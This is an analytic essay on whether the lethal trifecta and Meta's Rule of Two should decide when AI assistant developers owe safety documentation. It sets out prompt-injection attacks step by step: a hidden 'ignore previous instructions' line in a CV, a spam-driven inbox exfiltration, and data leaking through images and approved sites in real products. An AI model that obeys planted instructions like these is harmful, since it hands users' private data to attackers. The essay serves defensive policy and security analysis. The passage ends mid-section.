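# Are Capability-Combination Tests Too Coarse to Trigger Safety Documentation for AI Assistants?

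## What the tests check and what safety documentation is

An AI assistant, which developers also call an agent, is a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece) with access to tools such as an inbox, a web browser or a company's files. It can do things that a plain chatbot cannot, like answering a week's mail or booking a flight, and it reads a lot of text written by strangers in the process. A stranger can plant instructions in that text, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

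Two short checklists from 2025 identify the assistants that prompt injection threatens most: the lethal trifecta, by the software developer Simon Willison, and the Rule of Two, by Meta, the company behind Facebook. Each is a capability-combination test, a yes-or-no test that flags a system when it has every capability on a short list. Safety documentation is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. A checklist can be sound security advice and still be a poor way to decide when a developer owes the public such an account. The main objection to using one for that purpose is that almost every useful assistant has every capability on the list.

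### Why a model obeys strangers

Prompt injection hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiting tool prompts a model to score each CV against the job's requirements, and a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

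Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run that text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it holds privileges on its user's behalf and an outsider may always find a way to make it use them.

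Developers of chat systems wrap each piece of text in a tag that marks it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and tool output should carry no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags work by training simple classifiers on models' internal activity. They put identical web text under each tag, so that the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. When they then ran a short conversation about gardening through one model, the style of the text overrode the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, at 83% with no tags, and at 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's.

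Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the same measure of confusion, from 2% where the classifiers measured the least to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation alone doesn't show that confusion caused the leaks. But in another experiment, the team reworded planted texts to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

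Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the problem into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of some text and has to judge whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

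where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At 0 the observer is tossing a coin. At 0.9 the error is 5%, and it vanishes only at 1. The paper adds that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover an unlimited number of disguises. Its conclusion is that nothing inside the model can guarantee perfect prevention.

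The theorem is weaker than it sounds. For single words the overlap is trivial, since "send" starts out as the same string of numbers wherever it appears. For the deeper layers, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it, though the gardening experiment makes the assumption plausible. An error rate above zero could also be tiny. And the theorem doesn't cover systems in which a program separate from the model decides which actions to allow, which is roughly the design both checklists point developers toward.

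Training narrows the gap in practice. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm trained small models to check before each action whether it served the user's request. In a public test bed, ready-made attacks then succeeded on less than half a percent of attempts on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 hard cases, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks had already worked there on an unprotected model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates labels and warnings in the prompt as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation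 of instructions from data as an open research problem and does not assume it is achievable.

Vendors have conceded much the same. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser with a built-in agent, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

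### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison warned people who connect tools to a model about the lethal trifecta, which is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outbound channel. Untrusted content is any text or image reaching the model that an attacker could have written or altered, such as the mail in an inbox, which anyone can send. An outbound channel is any way for the assistant to pass information to an outsider, including less obvious ones such as a web request, an image that loads from the attacker's server, or a link for the user to click. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three in a single tool. It could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes where the attacker would see them. He advises avoiding the combination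 altogether because he does not trust filters that catch only most attacks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed at the end of October. It draws on Willison's list and on a rule of almost the same name for Chromium, the code underneath Google's Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

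- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or placing an order. A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context window, which is the text currently available to it.

Meta's three properties resemble the trifecta's but cover more. For example, a hypothetical assistant that tidies a shared folder reads documents contributed by outsiders and can rename and delete files, but it can't send anything out. Nobody can steal data through it, so the trifecta is incomplete, but a planted instruction could wipe the folder, and the Rule of Two counts all three properties. Another hypothetical assistant reads public bug reports and can restart a company's servers. It may see nothing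 private, but the servers are still a sensitive system under [B]. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, confirmed this reading of [B] during a dispute over property pairs that Meta's diagram had first labelled "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state because his trifecta covers only data theft.

Meta explains its rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. The attack on it runs as follows:

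1. An attacker sends the user a spam email with a prompt injection inside.
2. Email-Bot reads the spam along with the rest of the mail. This takes [A].
3. The model treats the planted text as an instruction and gathers the private contents of the inbox. This takes [B].
4. It calls its tool for sending new email and forwards what it has gathered to the attacker. This takes [C].

Removing any one property stops the attack. Without [A], Email-Bot processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the injection never reaches the model. Without [B], it runs somewhere with no sensitive data, such as a test environment, so the injection may well work, but there is nothing worth stealing. Without [C], it can write only to trusted recipients, or can send a draft only after a person has checked it, so the attack fails at the last step. An inbox assistant that ignores strangers is less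 useful, and one with no access to the inbox is nearly useless, so most people would want the version that checks outgoing mail.

Some tasks need all three properties at once. Meta allows this if the agent does not run autonomously and has at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation". An agent may also change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then switching to internal systems with its outside communication disabled.

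Human approval counts in two ways in Meta's scheme. In the Email-Bot example, a person who checks each draft removes [C]. In the exception, a person who checks actions makes up for having all three properties. Either way, someone reviews the email before it is sent, so a developer choosing a design can ignore the difference. But it matters to anyone counting properties to reach a yes or a no, because the same product has two properties on the first reading and three on the second.

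It is uncertain how much protection the approval provides. Meta itself mentions users who confirm a warning blindly. Willison relays a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a permission request that had become a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was arguing for an automatic alternative to such requests, but even with a much higher refusal rate, users would approve many dangerous commands.

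### Kinds of safety documentation

Safety documentation runs from a few paragraphs to a long report. The shortest kind is a launch note, which announces a feature, names its known risks and tells users which settings limit them. A help page gives similar information and stays up after launch. OpenAI is fairly candid on its page for Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that the mode does not keep prompt injections out of the content ChatGPT processes. Willison also infers, though the passage does not say so outright, that ChatGPT in its default settings lacks robust protection against determined data theft.

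Explainers describe the mechanism in more detail. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to deal with overnight email and a planted message leads it to send the user's bank statements to an attacker. It then lists OpenAI's safeguards and advises users to lower the risk by staying logged out where they can and giving narrow instructions. The post contains no test results, so readers cannot tell how likely such an attack is.

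The Atlas post of December 2025 is a different type of document, a security update published after launch. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses, and one attack it found made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI describes the attack and the retrained model it shipped in response, but again gives no success rate from before or after the retraining.

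Some launch articles do give figures. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software approves actions in place of the user, the default for most plans of its coding agent. Its article reported that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios against three current Claude models, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison called these "big claims", wrote that he would love to believe them, and asked for more independent confirmation. He was not sure how any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package tells the agent to fetch a second package that steals the data. Anthropic's article also reported that auto mode would have blocked 89% of harmful actions.

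The most extensive form of safety documentation is the system card, a long report issued with a model or product that describes its safety tests and their results. Outside researchers can use these results in their own work. For example, to study how models held up against standard attacks, Ye and colleagues took the rates for OpenAI's models from the company's official model cards and reported them alongside their own measurements. A requirement to "publish safety documentation" can therefore mean anything from writing a paragraph to running a testing programme, and an objection to the longer document may not apply to the shorter one.

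### From design rule to documentation trigger

Neither Willison nor Meta proposed a disclosure rule. Willison has written that the whole point of his framing is to remove one of the three capabilities, and Meta offers its rule to developers who are comparing designs. Using either list as a trigger, meaning a rule that decides when a developer owes safety documentation, is a reconstruction. Before a developer released a new feature, someone would check the assistant against the list with the feature switched on. If every capability was present, the developer would have to publish safety documentation for the feature. Otherwise, it would not.

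Is a capability-combination test good enough for deciding when an AI assistant needs safety documentation, or does it group together so many different assistants that a finer measure would work better? Such a measure could be how exposed the assistant is to attackers, how often attacks on it succeed, or how much damage it could do once hijacked.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, a flagged assistant should not run unsupervised, so the developer changes the product. If a flag instead triggers documentation, the developer has to write the assistant up but can ship it unchanged. A mistaken flag then wastes staff time and some of the readers' attention, whereas under the Rule of Two it may deprive users of a feature they wanted. Supervision satisfies Meta's rule, but people who will be asked to approve an assistant's actions might reasonably want documentation of what happens when they approve the wrong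 one.

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. A needless flag requires documentation that would tell the public nothing useful about risk. Suppose Email-Bot, which already has all three properties, gains a button that sorts mail by date. A trigger that looks at the whole assistant would require a document that repeats the last one, because the assistant still has all three. In a miss, the trigger requires nothing even though the feature carries a risk that people have reason to know about. The recruiting tool would be a miss for the trifecta if it had no outbound channel, since a candidate could still cheat the other applicants without the tool sending any data out.

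Because the test flags only systems with every listed capability, a longer list produces fewer flags and more misses, while broader entries do the opposite. Private data falls within Meta's [B] and an outbound channel within [C]. So every assistant with the full trifecta also has all three of Meta's properties, provided that the evaluator counts capabilities over the same session and gives no credit for supervision. If the Rule of Two were used as a trigger on those terms, it would catch everything the trifecta catches and produce at least as many needless flags.

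## The case for a yes-or-no test

Willison's case for the trifecta starts from the view that in application security, as he now puts it, "99% is a failing grade". He made the same argument in 2022, almost three years before he named the trifecta, when developers were proposing to stop prompt injection with a second AI model that would screen the text going into the first. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) replied that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers will look for the 1% gap and find it.

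### Why 99% is a failing grade

Suppose a filter stops 99 attempts in 100, and an attacker keeps rewording the same email. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to 63% after 100 emails and 95% after 300. Email is nearly free. The position is worse if "99%" means that the filter stops 99 kinds of attack out of 100, since an attacker who finds the hundredth kind can use it on every target until somebody notices. Attacks also spread easily. As Willison observed, anyone who can type English can write one, and people quickly adapt each other's.

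Willison (2025) also objects that nobody can tell when a filter is complete. No one fully understands what a language model can do, so a developer who patches a hole with more AI cannot know whether the patch covers everything. He cites the fix for SQL injection to rebut the common reply that no security fix is certain to work. A programmer can apply that fix wrongly, but once someone reports the mistake and the programmer corrects it, the protection is complete.

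The Economist suggested a more relaxed standard in September 2025. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, discusses the magazine's comparison with Victorian engineers, who built structures far stronger than necessary because they could not trust their iron. He mostly agrees with the comparison for building on language models, but not for securing them. Unlike weak iron, which fails by chance, an attacker chooses which weaknesses to target.

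So Willison would rather remove a capability than trust a filter. He usually picks the outbound channel, which he considers the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. Restrictions can have gaps too. Anthropic limits the web addresses that Claude's page-fetching tool may open, so that a hijacked Claude cannot put private data into an address it constructs. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used a gap in this rule to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The gap was a specific mistake, like one in a badly written database query, and Anthropic closed it by withdrawing one of the tool's permissions.

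Even Willison doesn't apply the standard in every case. In 2022 he acknowledged that a 95% defence may be good enough for some applications, and that it doesn't matter much if a user types something malicious and only that user sees the weird answer. His failing grade applies where a successful attack would do real harm.

### Four arguments for using the test as a trigger

The four arguments below extend Willison's case to documentation, so they are reconstructions too.

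The argument that a 99% filter is an inadequate defence applies only partly to documentation triggers. A trigger that caught 99% of the features worth documenting would be excellent, because one missing launch note doesn't expose anyone's inbox. But if a filter that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate, having one shouldn't exempt a developer from documentation. Neither should the very low attack success rates that developers report for 2026 models.

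**The capabilities are necessary.** Stealing private data through prompt injection takes all three capabilities, as in the attack on Email-Bot. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, accordingly describe the trifecta as the three preconditions for data theft. A "no" from the test is therefore very informative, because it rules this kind of theft out. The value of a "yes" depends on how many assistants get one. Since every assistant open to such theft is flagged, the probability that a flagged assistant is open to it is

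P(open to theft) ÷ P(flagged)

Suppose 5 out of 100 assistants have an exploitable flaw of this kind. If the test flags 50 of the 100, including all 5 with the flaw, then 10% of flagged assistants have it, which is double the overall rate. If the test flags 95, including the same 5, the figure is 5.3%, and the public learns almost nothing from the flag.

**Anyone can apply the test before launch.** It depends on what an assistant is able to do, which a developer has to settle to build it. Google's Chrome team has its own Rule of 2, dating from 2019, which concerns ordinary software flaws and lists untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison quotes the team's guideline that it will generally not approve a new feature involving all three. This shows that a yes-or-no test can work as a gate on individual features, although Chrome uses its test to decide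 on approval, not publication.

An assistant's capabilities are harder to establish than a browser feature's, because users often assemble assistants themselves. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer support system for everyday work, which gives attackers a route between them. The developer did not choose that combination, so an evaluator would have to count every capability users can add, not just the built-in ones. Errico and colleagues also point out that nobody can know beforehand which tools an agent will call, or in what order. This is less of a problem for a capability test, which needs only the list of tools.

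**Outsiders can check the answer.** A journalist or a customer can usually find out from a help page whether an assistant reads email and browses the web. Few agents have their own system card, so outsiders seldom have test results to consult. On 13 May 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork*, a guide to the risks of a new Microsoft agent that inherits its user's access to files and can send email. Finding a working attack takes much longer than checking what an assistant can do. The co-founder of Aim Security, another security firm, told Fortune that his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

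**A checklist leaves less room for favourable measurement.** An attack success rate depends on the test chosen, as two recent examples show. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, and try to make it leak a secret. Willison reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. PromptArmor reports in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that its attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which was running on newer Claude models, succeeded in all five trials. Irarrázaval's attackers had to use email that the assistant had been told to distrust, while PromptArmor hid its instructions in a file that the user had uploaded as guidance for the agent. A developer free to choose between tests like these could truthfully publish a success rate of 0% or 100%.

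Raters can score the same risk differently even when none of them wants a favorable score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of a flaw in its 365 Copilot at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 on the same scale. A yes-or-no test is also open to dispute, since a developer can argue over what counts as private data or as an outbound channel. But outsiders can follow and contest such arguments about definitions without access to the developer's laboratory.

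### Data-theft flaws in shipped assistants

By June 2025, Willison had listed fourteen earlier products with flaws of this type, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Removing one capability stopped the reported attacks, which is some evidence for his diagnosis. Five later cases show how much a reader could have predicted from the product description.

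The clearest example is GitHub's MCP server, the connector from Willison's original warning. An MCP server connects models to outside tools using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that GitHub's server could expose private information about its user, including the names of private code repositories. All three capabilities were visible from the start because the server offered them as features.

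The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot became public on 11 June 2025, five months after Aim Security had reported it. An attacker could have reached emails, spreadsheets and chats by sending the user a single email. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw and no customers were affected. Only two of Copilot's capabilities were obvious, reading private files and reading incoming mail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The data left when the user's screen automatically loaded an image, despite filters meant to prevent that. A specialist might still have been suspicious, since *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak from Copilot through clickable links, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024.

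Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building business agents, had a similar flaw that exposed customer records, such as the email addresses of sales prospects. Noma Security reported it on 28 July 2025, and Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fixes to 8 September and publication to 25 September. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), the flaw affected organisations that let the public submit enquiries through a web form, so the private data and the untrusted content were both easy to spot. The outbound channel was again an image, and Salesforce had tried to restrict where images could come from.

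In January 2026, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for everyday office work, PromptArmor demonstrated the theft of files containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the attack. Cowork's capabilities were visible at launch, and Anthropic had warned of "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access". Anyone who followed the subject could also have known about the weakness, which *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (Security Boulevard, 2026) traces to October 2025, in an older Anthropic product. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the system in which Cowork runs.

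In May 2026, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use Microsoft's Copilot Cowork to obtain a user's files from SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. The agent's access to files and ability to send messages were already known. Microsoft had promised in its documentation that the agent would ask permission before sending an email, but PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. An evaluator who accepted human approval as closing the outbound channel would have relied on that promise and cleared the product.

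The developers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Agentforce and Claude Cowork had limited outgoing traffic to approved sites, but in each case data escaped through an approved site. A trigger that counted such limits as protection would have missed all three. To catch them, the evaluator would have to count every web request, link and image as an outbound channel, even if it was behind a filter or approved list. This strict reading fits Willison's distrust of filters, but it would also flag some assistants whose restrictions work.

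### How the cases were chosen

The five flaws were real, and four affected products from Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic that ordinary office workers use. But the five cases were demonstrations by researchers. Reddy and Gujral found no evidence that criminals had used the 365 Copilot flaw, and in September 2025 Willison told The Economist that "we’ve not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this".

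More basically, these cases are weak evidence for the test because people collected them for fitting it. Willison files such cases under a tag named after the trifecta. This kind of theft requires all three capabilities, so every example of it will fit the test, whether or not the test is useful as a trigger.

Let a be the number of flagged products that failed, b the number of flagged products that never failed, and c the number of unflagged products that failed in some other way. The share of all failures that the test would catch is a ÷ (a + c), and the share of flagged products that failed is a ÷ (a + b). The record gives only part of a and contains no data on b or c.

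Brodt and colleagues' table of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 gives some hints about c. Going by the outcomes they list, 20 involved data theft and 16 ended in something else, such as running an attacker's code or taking control of household devices. In one of these, an attacker persuaded an AI agent to transfer $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. The trifecta could easily miss that agent because it held money rather than secrets, while Meta's Rule of Two would count the wallet as a sensitive system and the payment as a change of state. But 16 in 36 is not the test's miss rate, because some of those assistants probably had all three capabilities, and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, so theirs is also a collected sample.

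Almost the only example for b is Irarrázaval's assistant, which held a secret, read strangers' email, presumably had some way to reply, and never leaked. Assistants that don't leak rarely make news, and Aim, Noma and PromptArmor all work in AI security, so they have a strong incentive to publish the attacks that succeed. Estimating b and c properly would require a list of every assistant released in some period, scored at launch and followed afterwards, including those no researcher has tried to attack.

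## The objection that almost every useful assistant would be flagged

The over-flagging objection starts from the claim that people want an assistant because it combines the three capabilities, so it doesn't depend on knowing which assistants have failed. Programmers argued about this online in November 2025, within days of the Rule of Two's publication. One asked whether most of the value of language models for the general population didn't require all three. The commenter added that with only two, a person has to stand in for the third, and that person will approve everything unread unless they know enough, and get few enough requests, to check each one.

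Another commenter compared the rule to the CAP theorem, which holds that a database spread over several machines can guarantee at most two of three desirable properties. One of the three is hardly optional, so in practice the designer chooses between the other two. A blunter critic thought the rule's three properties merely described computing, in which a program reads something, processes it and writes a result.

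These commenters were criticising a design rule, and none of them mentioned documentation. Extended to a trigger, their complaint becomes the following argument, which is a reconstruction:

1. An assistant is useful to most people because it knows their affairs, reads material from outside and acts on their behalf.
2. Those functions bring private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel with them, so almost every useful assistant has the full trifecta.
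3. A capability-combination test flags every assistant that has the full trifecta.
4. A trigger that flags almost every assistant gives hardly any help in deciding which ones need documentation.
5. So a capability-combination test is a poor trigger.

Meta would presumably dispute the claim about usefulness, because its post describes three agents meant to do real work with two properties each. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the customer's details, but a person confirms every booking and the agent can open only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant browses freely in an isolated environment (a sandbox) without the user's logins. A coding agent works on a company's live systems but reads only text whose authors the company trusts.

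Only the research assistant is a clear counterexample. It does research in a browser without knowing who its user is, and it would be useful to plenty of people. The travel assistant relies on human approval and restricted web requests, but a trigger has to ignore such limits to catch leaks like those from Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Cowork. The coding agent relies on a filter, which one commentator who annotated Meta's post thought would be very difficult to build because most code changes carry no signature to prove who wrote them.

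### What developers of thirty agents publish

How many assistants have all three capabilities is an empirical question, and the nearest thing to a census is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each, including its price, the information it can read, the actions it can take and any safety tests its developer has published.

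The team started from 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a goal through several steps, handle loosely worded tasks and change things outside the conversation, which in practice meant having write access to a computer. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills, and it had to be popular or come from a prominent developer. Twelve are chat products, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

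Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no tests. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. An empty field therefore means the team found nothing public, even if the developer has extensive internal documentation. Empty fields are still the right thing to count when the question is about public documentation.

They found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. The count of four cards may be too high, because a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and the Google system as having their own, and the sample entry for Claude Code takes its safety results from the system card for Opus 4.5, an underlying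 model. The gaps are widest among business platforms, where 66% of the safety fields are empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

A defender of the test could use these figures to argue that if hardly any developer publishes proper documentation, a rule that flags nearly every agent may be appropriate. But this defence makes the test unnecessary. If every general-purpose agent should have documentation, a one-line rule can require it, and nobody has to decide whether loading an image counts as an outbound channel.

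### How many have all three capabilities

The Index has no field for the trifecta, so an evaluator has to infer it from what an agent can observe, do and remember. Agents had to have write access to be included, so nearly all 30 should have Meta's property [C]. Twenty support MCP, through which a user could add a mailbox or a company database. An evaluator who counts everything a user can add would have to flag at least those 20, or two thirds of the agents.

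Individual entries in the AI Agent Index show why a more exact figure is hard to give. ChatGPT Agent can browse the internet and act on websites, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry, and can connect to accounts such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The *Comet* entry describes a browser by the search company Perplexity that reads web data and acts on web pages. Perplexity advertises it for "wrangling inboxes" and "staying on top of finances", so it is meant to handle private data. The *Claude Code* entry lists the file system, typed commands and MCP tools both as things the agent can read and as things it can act on.

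The other two entries are inconclusive. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry, ordinary ChatGPT can only return text and images to its user. That would leave it with no outbound channel, and it would be odd to include it in an index that requires write access. But the same entry lists internet access and MCP support, and a web request can send data out.

It is unclear whether the agent in the browser Opera Neon has access to private data. The AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry describes the agent as working in a sandbox much like a blank browser, but *Opera Neon Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, reports that it reaches the user's logged-in accounts by default.

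| Product | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channel | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Connected accounts | Web pages | Actions on websites | Yes, once the user connects an account |
| Comet | Inboxes and finances, as advertised | Web pages | Actions on websites | Yes |
| Claude Code | The user's files | Files, command output, MCP tools | Commands, MCP tools | Yes, unless human approval removes a capability |
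| ChatGPT | Chat history and saved memories | Web pages | Web requests, if they count | Unsettled |
| Opera Neon | Sources disagree | Web pages | Actions on websites | Unsettled |

Three of the five products would clearly be flagged and two could go either way, so the flag rate is between 60% and 100%. The products are not a random sample.

The Index is also skewed toward products the test would flag. It includes only agents that can act and excludes specialised ones, so even if the test flagged all 30, that would show only that prominent general-purpose agents have the trifecta. The test would not flag a translation tool or a chatbot that gives a museum's opening hours, though both are useful assistants. The objection is therefore well supported for the products that most need watching, but it remains unproven for assistants in general.

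The list is also becoming outdated. OpenAI has deprecated one of the 30, its Atlas browser, according to a notice on *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

### What a flag is worth when nearly everyone gets one

In an invented set of 30 assistants, three have a serious flaw, and the test flags 28, including those three. A flagged assistant has a 10.7% chance (3 ÷ 28) of having the flaw, only slightly higher than the 10% chance for an assistant picked at random from the whole set.

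In information theory, the unit for how much an answer tells its reader is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the test flags a share p of assistants, its answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For p = 28/30 this comes to about 0.35, against the 1 bit of a test that flags half.

Even 0.35 flatters the test, because H measures only how varied the answers are. A coin toss would score a full bit and reveal nothing about flaws. The better measure is how far the answer reduces uncertainty about the flaw itself. With three flawed assistants in 30, that uncertainty is H(3/30), or 0.469 bits, at the start. After the test, nothing remains uncertain about the two unflagged assistants, and the 28 flagged ones leave an average of

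(28/30) × H(3/28) ≈ 0.458

bits. The test has removed about 0.01 bits, or 2% of the uncertainty. Had it flagged 15 assistants including the same three, a flag would have doubled the chance of a flaw to 20% and removed about 0.11 bits, ten times as much.

The same happens with real figures. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents. If a test flagged 28 of the agents, including all eight, the share with a reported problem would be 28.6% among flagged agents, compared with 26.7% among all 30. Reported problems are only a rough proxy for serious flaws, though. The incident listed for Claude Code is an espionage campaign that someone ran with AI, which is a different problem from prompt injection, and some of the other 22 agents may have attracted less scrutiny.

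In the invented set of 30 assistants, the test clears two and spares their developers a document. Whether that justifies running it on all 30 depends partly on the burden each flag places on developers under existing disclosure rules. But the objection is right that a test that flags 28 of the 30 fails as a guide to where the public should look.

### Product, default settings or session

The figure of 28 depends on what the evaluator counts as one system. There are at least three options: the product with everything a user could add to it, the product in its default settings, or a single session.

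Suppose 28 of the 30 assistants have all three capabilities after users have connected every available account, but only 12 have them when first installed. Testing the default settings cuts the flags by more than half. If all three flawed assistants are among the 12, the chance that a flagged assistant is flawed rises to 25%, and the trigger becomes useful. But if two of the flaws appear only when someone connects a mailbox, the trigger misses them. Only one of the 12 flagged assistants is then flawed, or 8.3%, which is lower than the 10% rate in the whole set. Users do create the combination themselves, as the product manager in Errico and colleagues' example did.

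Defaults can also be hard to establish. The Index entry for ChatGPT Agent lists access to chat history and saved memories in one field, but another field lists memory as disabled at launch. Defaults change too, as when Anthropic let software approve Claude Code's actions by default in August 2026. The agent gained no new capability, but an evaluator who had treated a person's approval as closing the outbound channel would then have counted three capabilities instead of two.

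Meta counts by session, which makes sense for a developer deciding how an agent should run. A Claude Code session that is cut off from the network lacks an outbound channel, while another session in the same product may have one. But a trigger has to be applied before launch, when no sessions have taken place. The evaluator would have to check whether any session could combine all three, and for most products that is the same as testing the product. The two tests differ only where the software itself keeps sessions apart, for example by blocking internal systems in any session that has opened a web page. Even then, saved memory can carry untrusted text from one session into the next. One participant in the November discussion argued that whatever an agent writes after reading untrusted content should also count as untrusted.

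The flag rate depends as much on how loosely the evaluator reads each capability:

- **Untrusted content.** One commenter wanted to include the model's own weights, the numbers that training sets, since nobody knows everything that was in the training data. On that reading every assistant has this capability and the test shrinks to two questions. Others discussed a company's customer database, which sounds trustworthy until one remembers that strangers can add to it through a web form.
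- **Private data.** An inbox holds spam and personal letters together, and the commentator on Meta's post called telling them apart the big problem. Permission to read mail can thus supply two capabilities at once. Opera Neon's memory, which learns where its user lives, is private data on a broad reading even if the browser starts out blank.
- **Changing state.** The same commentator asked whether an agent's own internal state counts. If it does, saving a memory is enough to give ordinary ChatGPT Meta's property [C].

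The strict reading of "outbound channel" catches the leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Agentforce and Claude Cowork, but it also pushes the flag rate toward 28 in 30. A defender of the test can't legitimately use that reading to list the test's successes and then switch to the lenient one to estimate its flag rate.

### Kirin, a combination test that flagged few apps

A test of this type need not over-flag. William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel built one for Android phones, called Kirin, and described it in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (2009). Every Android app came with a list of the permissions its developer requested, such as using the microphone or sending text messages. When a user installed an app, Kirin compared this list with nine rules.

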